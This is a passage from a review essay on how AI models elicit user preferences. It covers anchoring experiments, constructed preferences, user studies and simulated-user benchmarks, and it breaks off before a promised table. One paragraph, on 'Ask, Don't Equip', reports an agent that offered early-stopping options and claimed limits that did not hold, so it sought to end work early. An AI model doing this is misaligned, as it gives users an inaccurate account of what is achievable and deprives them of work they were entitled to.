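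A system therefore can't confirm from consistent answers that a person already had a preference, because people who remember their earlier answers can stay consistent with an arbitrary starting point. The finding also weakens Boutilier's suggestion that doubtful readers should think of utilities as money, since the anchors moved money values most clearly.

The effect also appears when no money is involved. Ariely and colleagues asked 59 people whether they would rather drink a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade or listen to the noise for a stated time. The time was one minute for half of them and three minutes for the rest. They then asked how long people would listen to the noise to avoid the drink. The first group's answers averaged 82 seconds and the second group's averaged 162.

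### How much of a preference is stable

Economists who believe in stable preferences often blame such results on poor information or weak incentives. The experiments with sampled noises and higher stakes partly address this objection. The effects may also be smaller or less reliable than the first experiments suggested.

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated the experiment with the 10-cent and 50-cent anchors and urge caution about initial findings in general. The high anchor raised prices by about 29 per cent, roughly half the original effect, and this increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.253).

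*Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013), a Data Colada blog post about an earlier version of that paper, argues that this was not a failed replication. The new experiment had 12 per cent fewer participants, and nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. The estimated effect was 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval reaching 0.64, so the result was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one. However, the original estimate of 0.94 lies outside the interval.

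The experiment with social security numbers has a better replication record. Uri and colleagues report that one of them repeats it in class every year, most recently with tickets to see the comedian Jerry Seinfeld, and that another research team reproduced it with real decisions. They don't vouch for the effect in every setting. The evidence that anchoring exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

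The original experiments also gave evidence of stable preferences. Besides pricing the noise, the students ranked it against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk had gone off. Their anchors had no detectable effect on the ranking. In a smaller experiment, the anchors didn't significantly change whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vice. Anchors did affect comparisons in the drinking experiment, but there both the anchor and the answer were durations.

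People probably have more settled preferences about things they know well, but they may still not have a stable price for them. Someone who has taken the same train for ten years can say which side they like to sit on, and a number on a screen is unlikely to change that. Ariely and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Frederick and Fischhoff asked what people would pay for small and large quantities of household goods such as toilet paper and tuna. The difference in price was 2.5 times as large when the same person priced both quantities as when different people priced one each. People knew that more toilet paper was worth more, but how much more depended on whether they priced both quantities.

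In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample. An assistant can't correctly rank an experience for someone who doesn't yet know whether they would pay to have it or to avoid it.

A traveller needs only a stable ordering to choose between a quiet hotel and a noisy one at the same price. If the quiet hotel costs $60 more, they have to decide whether the quiet is worth $60, and the first price they saw may influence their answer.

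### Preferences formed while answering

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering questions or looking at options. Fischhoff's *Value elicitation* (1991) and Bettman, Luce and Payne's *Constructive consumer choice processes* (1998) are standard statements of the idea. In a later handbook chapter, Fischhoff (2005) describes people working out specific values from general, basic ones. Someone asked for the first time about a hotel with shared bathrooms may not have a view yet, but they can form one from what they think about privacy and cost.

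Bettman, Luce and Payne argue that people have limited attention, so they use different methods for different choices. A traveller comparing two hotels might weigh every feature, while one comparing fifty might first discard everything over $200. The two methods can lead to different choices from the same hotels, even if the traveller cares about the same things. This account fits preference reversals well, because people appear to process a bet differently when they price it than when they choose between bets.

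Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turn the idea into a model for AI assistants. They argue that most designers of assistants assume an expert user who can state a preference about any feature when asked. Under that assumption, an assistant's best strategy is to ask many questions. But someone buying their first hiking boots may never have heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), so asking what depth they want won't help, even though it affects what ground they can safely walk on.

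In the model, F is the set of all features and S_t is the set on which the user has formed a preference by turn t of the conversation. An expert has S_t = F from the start. Other users begin with a small set, and what the assistant does can add to it. Saracay and colleagues borrow three categories from the economics of information:

- A search feature, such as price, needs only a question.
- An experience feature needs examples, because the user knows what they like only when they see it.
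- A credence feature needs an explanation, because the user lacks the knowledge to form a view.

A question can add only search features, which examples and explanations can add too. The categories vary between people. For example, a tailor can answer questions about fabric that most shoppers can't.

Suppose six features of a trip matter to a traveller. They can state a preferred fare and departure time. They need to see some hotels before they know what style, layout and view they want in a room. They also need an explanation of why two flights on one ticket are safer than two separate tickets if the first flight is late. An assistant that only asks about all six features learns two preferences. It learns three more if it shows the traveller hotels and points out those features, and the last if it explains the tickets.

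The user also judges the final recommendations using only the features in S_t. A traveller who has never thought about the view can't tell apart two rooms that differ only in their view, so even if an assistant finds the ideal room, the traveller could choose the other one. Saracay and colleagues use the model to test AI agents in a shopping benchmark called CoShop.

For simplicity, the model assumes that one suitable example or explanation is enough, and that users never forget or revise a preference once they have formed it. Real users are likely to need more help and can change their minds, as Alice did about fast food.

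### The sweater study

Saracay and colleagues checked their model with 25 people recruited by word of mouth. Each participant imagined shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant and answered questions about ten features: price, gender, intended style, belt or tie, shoulder style, collar, placement of graphics, material, colour family and neckline. For each feature, they could write a preference, say they didn't care, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. After seeing any examples or explanation they had asked for, they answered the question again.

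When first asked, nobody stated either a preference or indifference for all ten features. Eleven people asked for both examples and explanations, and the other fourteen asked for only one kind of help. Requests for examples led to a written preference 85 per cent of the time, and requests for explanations did so 75 per cent of the time. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. People rarely asked for explanations, and when they did, it was mostly about shoulder style and belts or ties.

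The result that nobody answered everything would be unsurprising even if people could answer most of the questions. If people could answer 70 per cent of such questions immediately, and each answer were independent of the others, only about one person in 35 would answer all ten, and a group of 25 would contain no such person about half the time. For the same reason, a longer list of features makes it less likely that anyone has an answer for all of them, which is a problem for exhaustive enumeration.

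The way Saracay and colleagues classified answers could bias the results in either direction. Asking for examples took only a click, so some people who could have answered may have asked out of curiosity. The researchers counted "I don't care" as a settled preference at the first question, even if the person didn't know what the feature was, but they didn't count it as a success after examples or an explanation. Someone who looked at several collars and concluded that collars didn't matter to them would therefore lower the 85 per cent figure.

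A written answer is also weak evidence that someone has formed a preference, since some people might have written something only because the form asked again. A comparison group that got the same question twice with no help in between would show how often that happens. Asking everyone again a week later would show whether the preferences lasted.

Nobody bought or wore a sweater, and the participants were mostly under 30 and used AI tools often. Results from imaginary choices can persist when the stakes are real, as preference reversals did when Lichtenstein and Slovic used real money. However, the percentages could be quite different if people were spending their own money, or choosing a flight or a medical treatment. The study gives good reason to think that some people want help before they answer ordinary questions about clothes, but it can't show how common this is or whether the help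 leads to better purchases.

### Discovering a preference or shaping it

Although Saracay and colleagues describe users as constructing preferences, the assistant in their model can only discover them. The user has a target item from the start, and that item determines the preferred value of every feature. An explanation of fabrics can reveal that the user wants lyocell, but it can't lead a user whose target item is wool to want lyocell instead.

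The people in the sweater study had no target item, so their answers might have depended on what they saw. If most of the example sweaters had round necks, more people might have asked for a round neck. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the explanations, and a different choice of true facts could have made wool sound warmer or itchier.

Researchers could test this the way Ariely and colleagues tested anchors. They could show mostly round necks to a random half of the participants and mostly V-necks to the other half, then compare the answers. A difference would mean that the examples had shaped some preferences. No difference would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the preferences already existed, because both sets of examples could have led people to the same new preference.

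Shaping a preference isn't always objectionable. A traveller may start to prefer a single ticket after learning that a delay could leave them stranded if they book two separate ones. This preference follows from something they already cared about. They would happily give the explanation as their reason, whereas nobody would give their social security number as a reason for paying $56 for a keyboard.

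Many influences on a real booking fall between these two. A traveller learns something about a hotel from a photograph taken in good weather, but the photograph also flatters it. The first price on the screen is useful information if it is typical of the area, but an arbitrary anchor if an advertiser paid to put it there. The assistant can't avoid such influences entirely, because it has to show one hotel first. It could vary the order from one trip to the next and check whether the traveller's stated price limit rises and falls with the price of the first hotel shown. If it does, the assistant should be wary of treating that limit as a fixed budget and ruling out every hotel above it.

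## Studies of people answering an assistant's questions

An assistant has to find out what people prefer, even if they form some of their preferences while answering. It could ask the traveller for a written description, have them sort hotels into ones they would and wouldn't book, or hold a conversation. To compare such methods, researchers usually give a model a person's answers, have the person decide some new cases, and check how well the model predicts those decisions. This measures what people want on the day of the experiment, so a preference that would fade within a week counts as much as one they have held for years.

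### Dialogue against written prompts and labelled examples

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran a comparison of this kind with 388 people, most of them from the recruitment site Prolific. Each person worked on one of three tasks:

- Content recommendation: would they want to read a given online article?
- Moral reasoning: would it be acceptable to steal a loaf of bread in a given situation?
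- Email validation: does a given string of characters look like an acceptable email address?

Each participant had up to five minutes to convey their preferences by a single method. Some talked to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which made up cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions such as whether they enjoyed articles about health, or asked open questions about things like their hobbies. Others wrote a short paragraph describing what they wanted. In the article task, two more groups labelled real news articles as interesting or not. One group saw articles chosen at random, and the other saw articles from 15 clusters in turn, which covered a wider range of subjects.

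Everyone then answered yes or no to new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of a yes. A method's score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. For an article that GPT-4 gave 0.8, the method scored 0.8 if the person wanted to read it and 0.2 if they didn't. Li and colleagues tracked how far this score rose above GPT-4's score with no information about the person, so methods that raised it faster did better.

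Dialogue did significantly better than the other methods in the article and email tasks. In the article task, it outperformed both ways of labelling examples, and open questions did particularly well. The moral reasoning task showed no significant difference, but with about 30 people per method, that result is compatible with dialogue being modestly better or worse. Yes-or-no questions scored higher than written prompts in all three tasks, while the other kinds of dialogue were less consistent. The gains were also smaller and noisier when measured only by whether GPT-4 ranked the yes cases above the no cases.

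In the email task, the written prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. That could be noise, but some people described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A traveller could similarly write "direct flights only" and then accept a stopover that saves $300. An assistant that asks about made-up cases can discover such exceptions before it books anything. In the email task, asking about made-up cases was the only kind of dialogue that made predictions significantly better than having no information.

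People generally found dialogue less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. They also reported that the dialogue raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. This is an advantage over a written description, which can contain only what the person thinks to mention. However, those considerations came from GPT-4, so the result doesn't show that dialogue can find features that neither the person nor the model could suggest.

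The questions might also have changed what people wanted. Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each new case after a dialogue with the share after writing a prompt, and saw no shift. In the article task, about 90 people had a dialogue and 30 wrote a prompt, so the difference on any single article would have had to exceed about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. If the questions had consistently pushed people in the same direction, the effect would probably have shown up across many articles. But GPT-4 asked each person different questions, so if it influenced people in different directions, as the arbitrary prices in the anchoring experiments did, the effects could have cancelled out.

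### Two choices or a paragraph

In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), written descriptions also did worse than people's own choices. The AI agents never asked anyone a question, so the experiment tested written prompts rather than dialogue.

The 267 participants, all U.S. adults, chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They could see these choices while they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 more choices themselves. Their bonus could depend on what the agent chose, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Ellis and Huang gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each person and had it predict the later choices.

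| What Claude knew about the person | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude had written from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The written instructions added six percentage points over knowing nothing, and the choices added nine. The difference between the two, 71 versus 74 per cent, is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a choice in 13.

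Two choices did as well on average as the written instructions if the lotteries in each pair were closer in value, or if the pairs were designed to reveal unusual attitudes to risk. The easy pairs were not informative enough, because one lottery was clearly better and most people would choose it. This fits the earlier point that a question is worth little if the system can already predict the answer.

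People had trouble putting their preferences into words, though it could be done. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and predicted people's preferences almost as well as their choices did. This might be a reason for an assistant to ask people follow-up questions, though Ellis and Huang didn't test that. An assistant could also ask for two choices during a conversation, much as GPT-4 made up cases for people to judge.

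People's preferences between lotteries are unusually easy to learn from their choices. A standard formula that uses one number to describe a person's attitude to risk predicted 75 per cent of the later choices, about as well as Claude did with the same information. Two well-chosen questions can reveal a lot about one number. But if a traveller cares about ten features of a hotel, two choices leave it unclear how much most of them matter.

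The gap between choices and instructions was largest for people whose choices departed from expected utility theory, the standard account of decisions under risk. For example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of $45 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory requires the same preference in both. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for written instructions and 2.6 points for choices. The two methods were about equally accurate for people with no reversals.

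Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the one that predicted their choices better, which is not significantly better than chance. An assistant therefore can't rely on people to know which method suits them. It also can't assume that choices always work better than written instructions, because the instructions worked better for 28 per cent of participants.

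When a traveller's written instructions conflicted with their choices, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Such a traveller could therefore get a different booking depending on which model the assistant uses.

### Conversations that encourage reflection

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a dialogue meant to help people work out their preferences as well as report them. In the first study, 21 people watched scenes of characters collecting apples and rubbish on a small grid, where each character owned one of four orchards. Participants had to teach the system what they considered respectful behaviour.

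The system first showed the person a few varied scenes, and the person explained whether the main character was being respectful in each. The language model GPT-3.5 then guessed which features the person was using and suggested others they might consider. The person replied and could revisit the scenes if their view had changed. Finally, the system asked about the scene whose classification was most uncertain. Uncertainty was 1 if the model gave "respectful" and "disrespectful" equal probability, and 0.2 if it gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

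In a second study, nine people went through the same process with dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to harm one group or another. Everyone in both studies then labelled 50 scenes or dilemmas. Blair and colleagues compared the dialogue with a version that used people's explanations of examples without the reflective conversation, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per person.

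| | Respectful behaviour | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Accuracy with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy with explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average length of the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |

(The figures for respectful behaviour are balanced accuracy, which gives both answers equal weight even if one is rarer, so guessing scores 50 per cent.)

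The reflective dialogue beat the explanations alone in both studies, although the second had so few participants that the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. The dialogue did better than labelled examples on respectful behaviour but worse on the driving dilemmas, at least when the network received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers. A network that learned from pictures of the dilemmas reached only 67 per cent with one person's labels.

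Blair and colleagues emphasize that the dialogue needed only four or six examples from each person, but it took participants longer than labelling 30 cases would have. At the speed they labelled the 50 test cases, 30 labels would have taken about eight minutes in the first study, roughly half the length of the dialogue, and about seven in the second, well under half.

The results also depended on how much people agreed. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect. One considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others considered seven features each. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same features. A network trained on everyone's labels therefore did no better than guessing, despite having 21 times as much data as a network trained on one person's labels. Pooled labels worked well for the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more.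 An assistant may not need to ask each traveller whether they want a working shower, but it can't learn from other people what a particular traveller means by a "quiet" hotel.

Several participants said in interviews that the conversation had changed their idea of respect, sometimes because the model suggested a feature they hadn't considered. This makes the improvement in accuracy harder to interpret, because people labelled the test cases after the conversation and their labels reflected any change of mind it had caused. If the model suggested that picking up rubbish was respectful and the person adopted the idea, the prediction would improve even though the idea came from the model. Randomly varying the model's suggestions, like the necklines in the proposed sweater test, would separate the effect of learning people's preferences from the effect of changing them.

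### Talking about what has changed

These experiments all elicit preferences before the system acts. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, consider what should happen later, when an assistant that once understood its user no longer does. They have in mind assistants that help people exercise or eat well, and they describe three changes that can put the assistant out of step:

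- The context changes, for example because it starts raining before an outdoor run.
- The user's internal state changes, for example because they are tired or stressed.
- The user's desired behaviour changes, for example because they want to swim instead of run.

A traveller's assistant faces similar changes when a meeting is cancelled, when a delay leaves the traveller exhausted, or when the traveller loses interest in city breaks. Only the loss of interest calls for a lasting change to the assistant's record of the traveller's preferences. If the traveller chooses an airport hotel after one tiring delay and the assistant treats that choice as a new preference, it may keep booking airport hotels for years.

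Chen and colleagues propose a dialogue that either the user or the assistant can start. The assistant might start it because the user has ignored its advice, or as part of a regular check-in. The two first have a "support conversation" about the immediate problem, which might end with a new plan or with the assistant persuading the user to keep to the old one. If that isn't enough, the assistant moves on to a "user model conversation" about what the user values in general, and updates its model of the user.

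To find out how people might react, Chen and colleagues held two online focus groups with 13 people in total, whose average age was 26. The participants read six scenarios with scripted dialogues and discussed what they liked and disliked. They didn't use a working assistant, so the study can identify possible problems but can't show how common they are or whether the dialogue would help anyone.

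The participants objected most to questions that seemed judgmental or had no obvious purpose. One felt guilty when the assistant asked whether health was more important than comfort. Another didn't understand the purpose of recording whether convenience mattered. In one script, the assistant annoyed a participant by suggesting another outdoor activity after the user had said it was raining too hard for a run. One person said they would uninstall an app that kept asking after they had told it to stop. Chen and colleagues had deliberately made the assistant pushy in one scenario, but participants also complained about puzzling questions in others, particularly when the assistant moved from the immediate problem to the user's values.

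Those questions could reveal the most about what to do next time. Blair's participants were willing to spend a quarter of an hour on similar ones, but they had come to a study for that purpose. Someone who only wants to move a workout to Thursday may not welcome a discussion of their values. The focus groups suggested that explaining the reason for a question, offering alternatives and showing some sympathy would help.

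The participants also disagreed about when the assistant should ask. One wanted it to offer the workout every time, even when they were tired, while another wanted it to move the session without asking. Several asked why it couldn't learn from their behaviour, but people also disliked the idea of being tracked. Chen and colleagues suggest that users face a trade-off between privacy, effort and correct support. If an assistant neither watches the traveller nor asks them questions, it will often have to guess.

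### How many questions people will answer

*An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020) measured how long people keep answering a system's questions. Each participant read the description of a product from Amazon, which was then hidden. The system tried to find the product by asking whether particular terms were relevant to it, and the participant could answer yes, no or not sure. The system chose the question that came closest to splitting the total probability of the candidate products in half, and after each answer it displayed the 16 most likely products. Participants could stop whenever they liked.

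The system used the answers people gave in one group, and replaced them with the correct answers from the product description in the other.

| | Correct answers supplied | People's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
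| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Answers that contradicted the description | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that people will answer 11 to 21 questions on average, "but not many more than that". That limit is doubtful. When the system worked well, most people stopped because they had found the product, so the average measures how many questions the search took, not how many they would have tolerated. When it worked badly, people answered nearly twice as many. In a questionnaire afterward, about half of those for whom the system had worked well said they were willing to answer 6 to 10. Participants were also paid to complete the task, and people shopping for themselves might give up sooner or, for an expensive purchase, persist longer.

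Both figures are far smaller than the 8,769 comparisons needed to rank the 1,024 trips in the earlier example. At an average of about six seconds per answer, 21 questions take a little over two minutes.

The wrong answers are a bigger problem than the number of questions. If each answer had a 12.2 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 84 per cent of conversations with 14 questions would contain at least one mistake. A system that permanently rules out options after each answer would therefore often discard the right product. In practice, most of the mistakes came from a few questions, so removing ambiguous ones could help a great deal. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a similar experiment in which people answered an average of 15 questions per item and were correct 95 per cent of the time, perhaps because the questions were better.

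These mistakes are slips of memory or misunderstandings of the question. They can't be changes of preference, because the experimenters had told people what to look for. A traveller who is still working out what they want could make the same mistakes and also give unstable answers.

How a question is presented also affects how useful people find it. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) analysed ratings of a search engine's clarifying questions and found that those with three to five suggested answers were rated higher than those with two. A traveller may find it easier to choose between "near the conference", "near the station" and "near the beach" than to answer yes or no about each.

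### What happens in everyday use

Records from coding agents, which write and run software for their users, show how often assistants ask questions in real work. The largest collections belong to the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code. All the figures are self-reported, and Claude sorted the sessions into categories. Anthropic says privacy limits prevented its staff from checking the conversations by hand.

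According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. This suggests that it responds to its own uncertainty to some extent, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. (Tests with simulated users give some reason for concern. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), 53 per cent of agents' questions were about something the user had already stated.)

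At most about half of Claude Code's stops were attempts to find out what the user wanted. In 35 per cent of stops it offered a choice between approaches, though some of these choices were probably technical, and in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. Most of the other stops were to get test results, passwords or other access, or approval to act.

An agent's questions can also be a way to finish early. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes one long project to speed up a piece of software, in which the agent asked 35 structured questions, 24 of which included an option to accept the current state or stop. All the large improvements came after the human asked a question or challenged a limit the agent had claimed, and none came after the human supplied missing information. This was a single project, but it shows why the number of questions is a poor measure of their usefulness.

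Users also give information without being asked. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, one user asked an agent to edit a file that describes a project. The agent started installing software instead, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. Anthropic reports that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with roughly 20 per cent for newer users. Experienced users seem to prefer watching and correcting the agent to answering questions in advance. That works for code, which people can usually test and undo, but a traveller who notices a mistake after the assistant has bought a non-refundable ticket can't get the money back.

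Permission requests, which ask whether the agent may take a particular action, are a different kind of question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. If we knew only these rates, we would learn about 0.19 bits from the answer to a permission request and about 0.96 bits from the answer to a plan. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and they see it before the agent has done the work.

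People approved 97 per cent of the requests, but most of the actions were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The requests can still be useful, because one refusal might prevent the loss of a database. Anthropic also reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Independent confirmation would be valuable, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and Anthropic published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

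If the result holds up, the burden of a question isn't constant, although Boutilier assumed it was for simplicity. Each unnecessary question would also make later answers less reliable. For example, a traveller who has approved fifty hotel searches may approve a non-refundable fare without reading it.

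## Tests of AI agents with simulated users

Researchers often test AI agents with simulated users, played by language models, instead of people. People get tired of answering questions, and paying them to repeat the same conversation with every new agent would be slow and expensive.

Researchers might script a simulated traveller to want a direct flight, a fare under $400 and a checked bag. The agent starts with only a short request, such as "book me a flight to New York". The script also sets when the traveller reveals each preference, for example only in reply to a direct question about it. The agent has a limited number of messages and actions. When it has finished, a program or another language model checks its booking against the script. Because the researchers wrote the preferences, they know exactly what the agent should have found out, which they can never be sure of with a real traveller.

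### Preferences that emerge during the task

*ACCORD* has 100 shopping scenarios with about five preferences each, and 100 travel scenarios with about eleven each. Every preference is one of four kinds. The shopping agent searches a catalogue of 1.2 million products, while the travel agent makes two to four bookings and chooses each from about 14 options. Each agent can take up to 50 actions and send up to 20 messages.

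| Kind of preference | What the simulated user does | Shopping score | Travel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated but firm | Reveals it when the agent asks about it | 0.71–0.84 | 0.36–0.88 |
| Flexible | Admits to being flexible once the agent reports difficulty | 0.87–0.93 | 0.49–0.95 |
| Unachievable | Accepts a substitute once the agent says the original is unavailable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.21–0.61 |
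| Triggered | Reveals it only when the agent mentions the specific detail | 0.09–0.30 | 0.20–0.66 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, and the ranges cover five models: Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents score highest on flexible preferences, partly because they get some credit even when they miss one.

Every model satisfied all the preferences in fewer than 30 per cent of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 29.1 per cent in shopping and 21 per cent in travel. This measure is demanding when there are many preferences. An agent that independently satisfied each of eleven preferences 90 per cent of the time would satisfy all of them only 31 per cent of the time.

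The very low scores for triggered preferences in shopping are probably due in part to how the designers created them, by picking an unusual detail of a target product. In one scenario, the shopper wants protein powder in a 19-serving tub but reveals this only if the agent mentions that size. If the agent asks what size they want, the simulated user deflects. The agent may never come across the right tub among 1.2 million products. The relevant detail is easier to find among 14 travel options, and four of the five models scored between 0.42 and 0.66 on triggered preferences there. The shopping scenarios also contain only about 35 triggered preferences in total, which is too few to rank the models, although the gap between triggered and firm preferences is much too large to be due to chance.

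*ACCORD* calls triggered preferences the hardest kind in both domains. In travel, however, three of the five models, including Claude, did worse on unachievable preferences. For example, one traveller wants a business-class upgrade for under $150 but would pay up to $200. The agent has to learn the $150 limit, notice that no flight meets it, tell the traveller and get the higher figure, and it can fail at any step.

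The researchers also tried a prompt that made the agent state before every step whether it was uncertain about a relevant preference, then message the user if it was and act if it wasn't. Llama then asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5 per cent of the travel tasks, down from 95.7 per cent. (This version of Llama also has the lowest travel score in each row of the table.) GPT-5.1 did slightly better in shopping and slightly worse in travel.

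*ACCORD* says the prompt generally didn't change the agents' behaviour, but the figures for Claude don't fit this. With the prompt, Claude sent an average of 7.5 messages per travel task instead of 4.5. Its overall score only rose from 0.810 to 0.816, so the extra messages evidently weren't uncovering the preferences it had missed.

### Shoppers who need help before they can answer

CoShop, a benchmark by Saracay and colleagues, uses their model of people who need examples or explanations before they can form some preferences. It has 300 simulated users, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each is based on a real person's purchases or ratings, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The users start out aware of two to four preferences on average, although a typical item of clothing has about 37 features and a typical film or book has about 88.

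The agent can ask 20 questions and show ten items over up to five turns of conversation. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one of the five using only the preferences they have formed by then, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3 per cent of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but 27.6 per cent of the time after a conversation. The best result after a conversation in any domain was 56 per cent, by GPT-5.2 for clothes. For books, the best was only 20 per cent, by GPT-4.1 mini. The other two models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

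Part of this fall comes from having to use conversation, and part from users who can't answer. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 per cent when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 27.7 per cent when some preferences needed examples or explanations. None of the models volunteered technical explanations, so the preferences that depended on them never formed. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm things they had already made clear, and it ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two turns.

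The agents showed examples, but their descriptions often repeated features the user already knew about. Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue. GPT-4.1 mini's users then formed 61 per cent of their preferences, up from 44, and picked the target 46 per cent of the time, up from 36. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate rose from 19 to 30 per cent. But a simulated user can take in a description of a hundred features at once, and a person would probably skim it, so a better agent would have to choose the few features worth mentioning.

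Access to the user's past ratings didn't help these two models. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate actually fell from 36 to 24 per cent.

The 94.3 per cent figure is an upper limit, because no real shopper would begin by listing dozens of preferences. The test also counts only the exact target as a success, although someone looking for a thriller might be equally happy with another one. The drop to 27.6 per cent therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of shoppers would leave disappointed.

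### What missing information costs

In office work and programming, a request may leave out a file name, a deadline or a rule about what the agent may access or change. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from the instructions for tasks that agents could already do at least in part. They compared the agents' results with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user. This user knows the original instructions but answers only questions about the missing parts, and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement.

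The 285 altered tasks come from three existing benchmarks. The table covers the 100 tasks that involve using various software tools, and shows the percentage in which the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full instructions | Information removed | Information removed, able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 |
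| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 |

The size of the initial fall partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only those that the first three models in the table could already complete, which explains the scores of 100. They also selected the altered tasks so that half were ones agents had failed in every trial without the missing information. The recovery is a better measure of how much asking helps. By asking questions, each model regained between 43 and 67 per cent of what it had lost, but none returned to its original score.

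In the programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 per cent of its attempts, and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent of attempts and stayed at 79 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions.

Agents can also respond to information about how much their questions burden the user. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different notes about the user's availability and counted its questions over 300 attempts. Gain here means the increase in the average share of each task that the model completed.

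| Note about the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

The busy user answered 62 fewer questions than the user did with no note, which lost about 0.11 points per question. The waiting user answered 80 more, which gained only about 0.03 points per question. Claude therefore seems to have dropped some less useful questions when it learned that the user was busy, but it also dropped some that mattered.

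Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, separate three kinds of information that instructions may lack: the goal, the context (such as which data to use) and the constraints on what the agent may do. They ran 48 tasks with full instructions and with each kind of information either ambiguous or missing. The five models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in four harnesses (the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions), for 20,160 runs in total.

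This test has no simulated user, so agents that asked a question received no reply. To estimate the effect of a reply, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent had asked a question with the same system's average result when given full instructions. The figures below are percentages of runs, and success means completing the task without breaking the rules.

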